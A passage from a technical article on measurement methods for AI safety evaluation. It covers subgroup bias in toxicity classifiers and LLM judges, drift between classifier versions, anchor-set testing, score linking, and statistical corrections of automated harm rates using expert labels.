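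The AUC can be good even when there is a smaller shift in a group's scores. Even in version 6, a non-toxic sentence with "homosexual" outscored a non-toxic background sentence about 95% of the time. Borkan and colleagues measure this shift with the average equality gap, which compares a group's non-toxic texts with non-toxic background texts, and its toxic texts with toxic background texts. The shift may do no harm when a site only ranks comments for review, but with a badly placed threshold it can cause more false alarms for some groups than for others.

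All these measures need trustworthy labels for many texts in every group. Labelling real comments is worth the expense. Borkan and colleagues found that real comments produced lower AUCs and more variation between groups than templates did, although the groups with the worst results were broadly the same.

### How many texts the comparison needs

Suppose the classifier's false-positive rate is 5% in one group and 10% in another. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, need this many expert-negative texts in each group:

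n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With only 50 texts per group, the study would detect the difference less than one time in five, so finding no significant bias would be only weak evidence that there is none.

Differences in sensitivity take many more ratings to find when harm is rare. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes about 290 expert-positive texts per group. If 4% of outputs are harmful, a panel would have to rate about 7,250 random outputs per group to get that many, but only about 450 to get enough harmless ones to compare false-alarm rates. Audits that rely on random samples are much better at finding excess false alarms than at finding groups whose abuse the classifier misses.

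Comparing many groups requires an even larger sample. Ten languages make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of those pairs would differ significantly by chance alone. A simple correction for this more than doubles the required sample, to over 900 expert-negative texts per language. These figures also assume that the texts are independent.

### Functional tests such as HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses short English test cases to identify what kinds of text cause a classifier's errors, which a subgroup's error rate doesn't show. The researchers interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research, and chose 29 functions that a hate-speech classifier should perform. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements, and the other eleven contain harmless statements that resemble them,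 such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each case, with a kappa of 0.93, and the researchers removed the unclear cases, leaving 3,728.

Perspective's "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It was right on 28.4% of reclaimed slurs (those that members of a targeted group use among themselves), 15.6% of statements that quoted hate to condemn it, and 3.8% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die".

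Perspective's accuracy was almost constant, at about 80%, across the seven groups mentioned in the test cases, so a test that only swapped identity terms would have found very little wrong. The failures on reclaimed slurs and counter-speech still mainly affect the people whom hate speech targets, because they are the most likely to write such sentences. Accuracy can also be similar across groups but low. A commercial filter called SiftNinja scored between 23% and 28% for every group because it missed nearly all the hate.

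Functional tests need cases with undisputed labels, so they leave out much difficult material. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful. The cases have no surrounding conversation, and their mix doesn't resemble ordinary traffic, so the results can't be converted into an error rate for that traffic. A good result shows only that the classifier lacks one specific weakness. Some tests also don't work in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

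### Translated and matched texts

Researchers can compare languages by scoring the same content in each. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated German tweets about covid vaccines into English and ran Perspective on both versions. They report that a moderator using its scores would remove four times more tweets in German than in English. That figure is the median increase across many thresholds, about 430%, which means more than five times as many tweets. At a threshold of 0.7, they report ten times more.

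Machine translation might have softened the insults and made the English look milder, so Nogara and colleagues also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English, and found similar results. The Italian tweets and their English translations scored about the same, which points to German as the outlier. Ten exact values also accounted for more than a tenth of the German scores. This pattern suggests a fault in the model, though the researchers couldn't find any words that triggered it.

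The study is strong evidence that Perspective treated German differently. It doesn't show how many German tweets Perspective wrongly flagged, because no German-speaking panel rated them. Perspective can also underrate toxicity in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

Matched pairs also work for dialects. Sap and colleagues show that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of African-American English understand the second as an ordinary way of saying the first. The pairs need to be well matched, because a clumsy rewrite could look like dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which tests whether language models prefer standard English when continuing a text, keeps only examples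 that annotators find natural and on which the model's predictions are stable.

Dialect gaps still appear in newer audits. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, scored text in African-American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard American English. Average scores alone can't show whether the gap comes from classifier error or a real difference in toxicity between the texts, so the figure is most useful as a reason to collect expert labels.

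### When the experts are biased

All this assumes that the panel is equally accurate for each group. If it isn't, its mistakes can make a fair classifier look biased.

Suppose the example classifier scores 10,000 outputs in a dialect, and 400 are really harmful. Panellists who don't know the dialect wrongly call 480 of the 9,600 harmless outputs harmful. If their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier flags only 24 of those 480. The panel counts 880 harmful outputs, of which the classifier flagged 344, so its measured sensitivity is 39%. In a group that the panel rates correctly, it would be 80%. The classifier seems to miss more harm in the dialect, although its error rates are the same in both groups.

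The same number of panel mistakes can also conceal a real bias. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the harmless dialect outputs (960) instead of 5%, and the panel has the same bias, so that all 480 of its mistakes are among those 960. The comparison then counts 480 false alarms as correct flags. The measured false-positive rate is 5.3%, almost the same as in the other group, and measured sensitivity rises to 91%, so the classifier appears to work better for the dialect it penalises.

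Raters' judgements depend on what they know about dialect. Sap and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. When workers were told a tweet's likely dialect, their average rating of whether an African-American English tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't prove that the lower rating is correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a later study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African-American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

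Researchers can guard against this by including raters who speak the dialect. They can also recalculate the error rates using only those raters' labels. If the apparent bias disappears or reverses, the choice of raters is producing part of the result.

### Style and same-provider bias in LLM judges

When researchers use an LLM judge to compare models, each model's replies form a group, and the judge may make different errors on each group. Models differ in the length and phrasing of their replies, so a judge that gives long replies better ratings will favour models that write them, even if experts see no difference in safety. Researchers can test for this by writing matched short and long versions of the same reply, having the panel confirm that both deserve the same rating, and checking whether the judge rates them the same.

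Judges also tend to favour replies from their own provider. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cites earlier work which found that models recognised and preferred their own writing, and that the preference persisted even under a detailed rubric with objective criteria. His own July 2026 study tries to separate that preference from general leniency.

Afrasyab, a physician, took 50 medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A careful model should then say that information is missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50. The same models then judged whether the 200 replies were appropriate or overconfident.

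With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, GPT-5.5's own replies were overconfident 14% of the time, the second-best result. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, close to the worst. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5.5 is a lenient judge of everyone, as these shares of replies rated appropriate show:

| Replies written by | GPT-5.5 as judge | Average of the other three judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
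| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| The other three models | 83% | 78% | 5 points |

Subtracting GPT-5.5's general leniency of 5 points leaves about 11 points of extra leniency towards its own replies, but a statistical model's range for this extra leniency included zero. Across all four providers, the association was positive, with a p-value of 0.04. Afrasyab calculated the p-value by comparing the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings, so 1/24, or 0.04, is the smallest value the test could have produced. He also points out that, with one model per provider, GPT-5.5 may simply rate a familiar style more leniently.

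#### Agreement among the judges

The four judges agreed fairly well, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.65. To check their judgments, two independent clinicians and Afrasyab himself rated 50 of the replies without seeing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. The two independent clinicians agreed with each other on 74% of the replies (kappa 0.47). One rated 52% of the replies appropriate, and the other 70%.

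GPT-5.5 rated 84% of the same 50 replies appropriate, Claude 80%, Gemini 72% and Grok 66%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges called appropriate, so the judges' agreement didn't establish that their verdicts were valid. As with human raters, adding more judges doesn't remove an error that all of them make.

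It is less clear which clinician was right. Afrasyab suggests that one may have wanted a chatbot to ask questions before advising, while the other accepted conditional advice with a warning. After the deletions, 14 of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies were still answerable, and 7 weren't clinical decisions. One message broke off at "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini's reply said the message seemed cut off, guessed the question and answered it. GPT-5.5 marked that reply as overconfident, though a clinician might reasonably disagree.

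The clinicians rated only 12 or 13 replies from each model, far too few to measure whether a judge's error against experts differs between models. The evidence of same-provider leniency comes from comparing judges with one another. Afrasyab funded the study through his own company and was one of the three raters, but the leniency result holds without his ratings. He published every label, so others can check the result.

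### When one tool filters, labels and grades

A biased classifier does more damage when developers use it at several stages of building a model. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to remove text from training data. Other researchers used its scores to label training data for toxicity classifiers or to steer models away from toxic text, and then evaluated the results with Perspective too.

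Suppose the classifier flags many harmless texts in a dialect as toxic. Filtering removes those texts before training, so the model trains on less of the dialect and may handle it worse. When the same classifier then grades the model, it flags few outputs, partly because the model seldom writes in the dialect. A second model that used the dialect naturally would get a worse score because the classifier repeats its error when grading.

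Detecting this problem requires independent evidence, such as labels from people who speak the dialect, because more data scored by the same classifier can't reveal it. An LLM judge can create the same loop when developers use it both to select training examples and to grade the trained model. Rakshit and colleagues' automated editor was a small example of this, since the same judge guided and scored it.

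### Remedies and what they cost

If the classifier's scores are uniformly too high for one group, a separate threshold can correct for this. It works when the subgroup AUC is high, because some threshold then separates toxic from non-toxic texts within the group. If the subgroup AUC is low, moving the threshold only exchanges false alarms for misses. Separate thresholds also require someone to identify each text's group, which is easy for German but error-prone for a dialect, and many texts mention more than one group. Each threshold also needs its own labelled texts.

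Those who control the model can address the cause of the bias by retraining. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the over-flagged identity terms. The false-positive equality difference fell by 29%, while AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 to 0.959). Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. But when Borkan and colleagues used real comments to test a later Perspective model built this way, they found improvement mostly in short comments and none for some groups, such as Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no extra examples. Retraining also changes the scores a model gives to the same texts, so scores from before and after are hard to compare.

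For LLM judges, researchers can exclude the judge from the same provider as the model under test. In Afrasyab's study, a different set of three judges then scored each model, and the sets differed in leniency, so he treats the resulting order as a sensitivity check rather than a corrected ranking. Using one judge from a provider with no model in the comparison would hold every model to the same standard, though that judge might still prefer one model's style.

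Sensitivity and specificity can be reported by group even for a closed classifier, although this doesn't fix the classifier itself. Hartmann and colleagues want separate validation for every supported language, because a single overall figure hides poor results in the languages served worst. The main drawback is the expert time required, and small groups will have wide intervals however the results are presented. Publishing the counts lets readers see whether "no difference" rests on 50 texts or 5,000. Comparisons between two versions of a model need the same breakdown, since unequal error rates can make an unchanged model appear to have changed.

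## How classifiers drift over time

Suppose a classifier flags 8% of a model's outputs one year and 5% the next. The model may have improved, but there are other explanations. The developer may have retrained or replaced the classifier, which is called instrument drift. People and models may have started expressing harmful ideas in words the classifier doesn't recognise. And if researchers use new expert labels each year to set the threshold or correct the rate, a more lenient panel can lower the figure too. Each of these changes needs its own check:

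| What has changed | How to find out |
|---|---|
| The classifier | Rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of texts, and compare the results with the earlier ones |
| The language | Have experts label a fresh sample from each period, and recalculate sensitivity and specificity |
| The experts' standards | Mix old texts in with new ones and have the panel rate them without knowing which are which |

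None of these checks can replace the others. An anchor set can't reveal problems with new slang, because its texts never change. Fresh labels might show that sensitivity has fallen, but this could be because the classifier misses more or because the panel has become stricter.

### Perspective's silent retraining

The best-documented case of instrument drift involves RealToxicityPrompts, a data set released in 2020. It contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, selected by their Perspective scores so that 25,000 came from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and count how often its continuations are toxic.

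In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same texts with Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper reports it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed in the other direction. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

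The retraining also changed how language models compared. HELM, a benchmark that then covered 37 models, had scored each model's continuations once and kept the results. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations when HELM was only about six months old. The share classified as toxic changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd, while a Microsoft model fell two places although its figure stayed at 9.6%.

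Papers that copied older results had the same problem. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, was compared with baseline figures from an earlier paper. Rescoring within months of publication lowered its worst-case toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. Rescoring also lowered the baselines, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than before.

The newer version of Perspective may well have been more accurate. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language justified updates, but object that Jigsaw made them without version numbers or a change log. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all. Rescoring shows that the classifier changed, but testing whether it improved would require expert labels for a sample of the 10,000 prompts that switched.

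### Drift between versions of LLM judges

Providers replace the models behind LLM judges every few months. Recent measurements of the effect of these replacements come mostly from grading essays and research papers. Some of the effects are very large, though their sizes may not carry over to toxicity.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 language models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On the same 183 papers, the share on the "accept" side was 52 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 5.5 than for Opus 4.6. Between two Gemini versions, the drop was 53 points on 60 papers. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't help; the gap between the two Opus versions was then 79 points. But the two Opus versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on one set of 57. A check based on correlation alone could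 therefore have missed a shift that reversed many of the verdicts.

To find the source of the shift, Guo also removed the scores from each version's written critiques and had both versions rate them. For Opus, swapping in the newer version's critiques lowered the accept share by an average of 35 points across the two raters. The newer Opus listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older one 12, and a third model judged that the paper's text supported over 80% of the weaknesses each version listed. Much of the drift seems to come from the newer version noticing more faults, and it isn't obviously wrong to be stricter. A safety judge that lists its concerns before giving a verdict could drift in the same way.

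A newer model can score more harshly or more leniently than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian student essays, scored out of 1,000. The average score fell in three pairs and rose in two, by between 19 and 133 points. Some replacements may make little difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no significant change in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models on four data sets. But if a new judge misses fewer cases and raises more false alarms, its accuracy can stay the same while the share of items it flags rises.

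The model can also change without the user choosing a new one. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked OpenAI's GPT models on the same materials-science task for 18 months and found that one update shifted the results within a day. Editing the prompt has a similar effect, so a new prompt needs the same checks as a new model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) gave the same Gemini model a stricter scoring prompt, and its average ratings of chatbot replies fell by up to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale.

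### Testing an anchor set

Suppose researchers rescore an anchor set of 400 texts after an update. Eighteen texts change from toxic to non-toxic and four change the other way. McNemar's test ignores the 378 texts whose labels stayed the same and asks whether the changes are lopsided:

χ² = (18 − 4)² / (18 + 4) = 196 / 22 ≈ 8.9

This gives a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.004 with an exact calculation. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the classifier hadn't changed.

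The test measures the direction of label changes because some labels change even when the classifier doesn't. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran a set of LLM judges five times on the same data and found agreement of 95.5% in the worst case. At that rate, about 18 of 400 labels would differ between two runs of the same judge, but roughly half should move in each direction. When Guo reran one of the Gemini models, two papers moved up and three moved down. When he replaced it with the newer version on another set of 60 papers, 33 moved down and none moved up.

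In the example, the share of anchor texts labelled toxic fell by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 5.8. It would be a mistake to add 3.5 points back to the model's rate. Suppose the classifier had originally flagged half of the 400 anchors. Then 9% of the flagged texts lost their flag and 2% of the unflagged texts gained one. If the same proportions held among outputs of which 8% had been flagged, the apparent rate would become

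0.08 × 0.91 + 0.92 × 0.02 ≈ 9.1%

The same update that lowered the rate on the anchors would raise it on the outputs, because unflagged texts are much more common among the outputs. To estimate the size of a shift, researchers should therefore use an anchor set that resembles the outputs, or weight the set to match them. The set should also include enough texts from each language and dialect to show whether an update affected only some languages or dialects.

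The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest shift that matters. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100. Yes-or-no labels carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so toxicity classifiers usually need more anchors. Storing the raw scores as well as the labels helps, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.75 on every toxic text would not change any labels at a threshold of 0.7.

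Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent tests a year at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Li simulated the common practice of retesting a rolling window of recent scores whenever a new one arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a bet that the judge has changed, with a starting stake of 1 and an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the judge is the same, the stake can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. This method raised false alarms in 3% of runs.

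Li's anchors also have human labels, and the test tracks the gap between those labels and the judge's scores. Changes in the product under test can't affect this gap, because the anchor texts don't come from the current product. Li tried the test on a switch between two Gemini models that raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. On chatbot replies, the test detected the switch in all 60 runs when it used 200 anchors and rescored one every fifth step, but in only four runs when it used 50 anchors and rescored one every twentieth step.

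### Cross-scoring stored outputs

An anchor set can show that the classifier changed. If researchers have kept the model's old outputs, they can find out how much of a trend the change explains by scoring those outputs with the new classifier too. In this invented case, the published figures are the 8% and the final 5%:

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 8% | 5% |
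| New outputs | Not yet scored | 5% |

The published comparison changes both the outputs and the classifier, so it can't separate their effects. In the top row, where the outputs are the same, changing the classifier lowers the rate by three points. In the right-hand column, where the classifier is the same, the old and new outputs have the same rate, so the whole apparent fall comes from the classifier.

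If the old classifier is still available, it can be run on the new outputs to fill the last cell. A result near 8% would confirm the finding. A result of 11% would mean that the classifiers disagree about whether the model got worse, probably because the new outputs include a kind of text that the two score differently. Experts would then need to label the new outputs on which the classifiers differ, along with a sample of the rest.

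Cross-scoring takes little work if researchers have saved the full text of each output, along with the conversation and the classifier's prompt where those affected the score. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs and the date of scoring. They also suggest that maintainers of benchmarks such as HELM rescore a control set whenever they add a model, and rescore every earlier model if the control set's results have changed.

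### Linking an old scale to a new one

Sometimes the old outputs are gone and only their scores remain. Researchers can then score another set of texts with both classifiers and work out a formula for converting old scores into new ones. The simplest formula adds the average difference. A linear link also adjusts for spread:

new score = new mean + (new SD / old SD) × (old score − old mean)

If the shared texts average 0.20 on the old scale with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.25, and 0.14 on the new one with an SD of 0.20, an old threshold of 0.70 becomes 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54 on the new scale. A third method, equipercentile linking, matches scores by rank, so the score exceeded by 8% of texts on one scale corresponds to the score exceeded by 8% on the other.

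Sunkavalli tested all three for converting judges' essay scores to the scale used by human graders. With 100 human-scored essays for each judge, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160 with a fixed adjustment and 154 with a linear link. Equipercentile linking did worse, at 178, because it fitted quirks of the small sample. Linking corrected averages very well. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have falsely lowered students' average scores by 133 points, and linking each version to the human scale reduced that to 0.1. But errors on individual essays remained large, because no formula based on the score alone can correct a judge that puts essays in the wrong order.

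A link between two versions' scores can also fail on new texts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, fitted linear formulas on 24 research proposals and tested them on others. For both pairs of judges they tested, Qwen and Gemma, the formula predicted the average shift less accurately than assuming no shift. The older Gemma's scores for the 24 proposals fell within a two-point range, which made the slope very uncertain. The newer Gemma also scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the older one did, so the average shift depended on the mix of weak and strong proposals. Even a formula fitted on the full pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores shifted.

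Linking could not work for a third pair because the newer version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. On code reviews, the same model continued to distinguish good work from bad. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend first checking whether the new judge still separates good texts from bad, and then whether the order has changed. They advise linking only if the scale alone has shifted, and rescoring the old texts if the order has changed.

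Toxicity classifiers can fail in the same way. Between Perspective's first and sixth versions, Jigsaw reduced the scores of harmless sentences that mention gay people. A linking formula fitted on comments full of identity terms would include that reduction, so it would convert scores for medical advice wrongly. Researchers should therefore fit the formula on texts from the same source as the outputs, and test it on texts they held back from the fitting.

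### Perspective's closure, archive and successors

Once Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with it. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February and offers no help with migration.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. Anyone who can still obtain those texts can score them with another classifier and link the two scales. However, the archive contains only identifiers and scores, and some of the original posts may have disappeared. Perspective provides no version number, so Hartmann and colleagues recorded the date of each query. Because they collected the scores between May and August 2026, researchers can't use the archive to recover the scale Perspective used in 2020, and an unannounced update during those months could have affected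 some of the scores. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves, which would solve most of these problems.

Hartmann and colleagues judge that none of the existing replacements offers both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public data sets, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but users call it as "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. A two-year study could therefore use two different classifiers without changing its code. Guard models with downloadable weights avoid this problem if users keep both the model and the policy they gave it. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels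 where possible, or open models whose scores have been checked against human labels.

### What a frozen classifier cannot fix

Keeping a fixed copy of the classifier prevents instrument drift, but language continues to change. In Britain, for example, "gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult. Suppose new slang lowers the running example's sensitivity from 80% to 60% while its specificity stays at 95%. The apparent rate would then be 0.05 + 0.55 × π, where π is the expert-judged rate. The apparent rate would stay at 8% even if π rose by more than a third, from 4% to about 5.5%. The anchor scores would not change either, so they would not reveal the increase in harmful outputs.

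Coded language is hard for a classifier to detect if it hasn't learned which group the language targets. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) put slurs and ordinary names for groups into the same template sentences. Perspective gave the slurs lower average toxicity scores than the ordinary names, and it apparently didn't recognise some of the slurs as referring to people.

It is harder to measure how quickly classifiers go out of date. *HALTT* (2026), which describes a lexicon of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites earlier studies in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on text from periods far from their training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell over the period, from 0.76 to 0.60 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.38 for the smaller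 mT0-large. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older meanings of words.

But F1 also falls when hateful posts become rarer, which seems to have happened here. FLAN-T5-small found no hateful posts in any year. If it labelled every post non-hateful, its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. With those shares, GPT-4o would have caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, and mT0-large about 49%. Most of the apparent decline in these two models would then come from the falling share of hateful posts.

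Their second experiment is better evidence because it changes only the wording. They replaced a familiar word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o did so for 9% and Perspective for 3%.

Automatic monitoring of the texts can suggest when to collect new labels, but a single overall measure may miss important changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) compared online comments from different periods and found that their overall distribution had barely changed, but the share containing identity attacks had risen by about three percentage points and the estimated risk of missing toxic comments had risen by about one point. Having experts regularly label a random sample is slower but doesn't require guessing in advance which kind of language will change.

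### When the experts change

Raters' accuracy can change within a single day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in one sitting and found that some became noticeably more or less accurate as they worked. Over months, a panel may also become stricter after a public scandal, or grow used to material that once shocked it. Ratings can also shift because the texts have changed, which may be why agreement fell slightly in the VERA-MH study.

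Hidden repeats help to separate these explanations. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, had two annotators mark sentences as annoying or not, among other labels, and secretly showed each of them 80 sentences twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 sentences and the other for 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. This suggests that the annotator's standard changed between sittings, but only two of the repeated sentences changed to "annoying", which is too few to confirm it.

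Researchers can check whether a toxicity panel's standard has changed by mixing a random sample of last year's texts into this year's batch, removing dates and model names, and comparing the new ratings with the old. If the panel now rates more of the same texts as harmful, its standard has become stricter. Including several of the original raters as well as new ones helps show whether individuals changed their minds or the change came from having different people on the panel.

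The sample must include texts that the panel originally called harmless. The panel in the earlier example, which errs on 2.8% of outputs, labelled 658 of 10,000 outputs harmful, including 269 by mistake. If a panel with the same error rate later re-rated only those 658, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first panel's, it would call about 385 of them harmful. That 41% drop would make standards seem looser even though they hadn't changed. Re-rating a random sample of all 10,000 avoids this, because new false alarms among the harmless outputs replace the ones that the second panel corrects.

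## Correcting automated rates with expert labels

In the running example, the classifier flags 8% of 10,000 outputs, but the panel would call only 4% of the 10,000 harmful. With this many outputs, sampling error is only about half a percentage point in either direction, so a researcher who ignored the classifier's errors would report a rate between 7.5% and 8.5%. That interval excludes the panel's 4%, and scoring more outputs would narrow it without correcting for the classifier's errors.

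Take the earlier random sample of 500 expert-rated outputs, with 20 harmful outputs (16 flagged) and 480 harmless ones (24 flagged). The expert labels alone put the rate at 4%, with an approximate 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. This estimate is right on average, but it ignores the classifier's scores for the other 9,500 outputs. Several methods combine the large scored set with the small labelled sample, and some of them give a wider interval than the expert labels alone.

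### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the best-known correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It takes the earlier formula, apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + J × π, and solves it for the expert-judged rate π:

π = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / J

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.04. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to LLM judges and derives a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

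The interval has to allow for errors in all three ingredients. A small error in the apparent rate changes the result by 1/J times as much. An error in specificity changes it by (1 − π)/J times as much, and an error in sensitivity by π/J times as much in the opposite direction. Squaring these effects and adding them up gives

variance = [a(1 − a)/N + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

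where a is the apparent rate, N the number of outputs with only a classifier score (9,500), Sp and Se the specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of expert-negative and expert-positive outputs in the labelled sample (480 and 20). The margin comes to 2.8 points, compared with 1.7 for the expert labels alone.

About 82% of that variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, even though the panel estimates specificity more precisely than sensitivity. The specificity estimate, based on 480 harmless outputs, is typically off by 1 point, while the sensitivity estimate, based on only 20 harmful ones, is typically off by 9. But specificity applies to the 96% of outputs that are harmless, so a one-point error in it shifts the corrected rate by 1.3 points. The same error in sensitivity shifts the rate by only 0.05.

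The correction does worse than the expert labels alone because it uses the labelled sample only to learn the classifier's error rates and ignores the direct evidence that 20 of 500 randomly chosen outputs were harmful. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the correction does better than the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and that is enough only when half the outputs are positive. If 4% of outputs are harmful and sensitivity is 80%, specificity must exceed 98%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, met these conditions. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

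Dividing by J adds more error when the classifier is weak, because the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J². Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a J of 0.09 for one judge on one model's biology answers, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. A correction based on that judge would divide by a number that might be zero. Fiedler also cites Greiner's 2003 finding that the corrected rate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. This could happen in the running example if the panel labelled only 50 outputs. The corrected rate would typically be off by about 4.3 points, while the raw 8% is off by 4. Reusing one error estimate for several models saves labels but can add bias.

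The corrected rate can also be negative, which happens when the apparent rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, the apparent rate would be 5.75%, and the estimated false-alarm rate would be higher than that in more than a fifth of samples of 500. Lee and colleagues cut the interval off at zero and stabilize it by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate. Their method gives an interval of about 1.2% to 7.0% for the running example.

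In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a gap of 11.3 percentage points between two experimental conditions. The Rogan–Gladen correction reduced the gap to 3.2 points, closer to the 7.0 measured by the study's main LLM rater. But the interval for the corrected gap ran from −14.6 to 19.7, so the corrected estimate left it unclear whether there was any gap.

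### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity, so there is no division by J. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the apparent rate and add the average difference between the expert's label and the classifier's:

PPI estimate = apparent rate + average of (expert label − classifier label)

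If harmful is coded as 1 and harmless as 0, the expert's label minus the classifier's is +1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for an agreement. The labelled sample contains 4 misses and 24 false alarms, so the average difference is −20/500, or −4 percentage points. Subtracting 4 points from the apparent rate of 8% gives a corrected rate of 4%. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call the "difference estimator".

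The apparent rate and the average difference come from separate outputs, so their variances add:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.0736/9,500 + 0.0544/500) = 0.021

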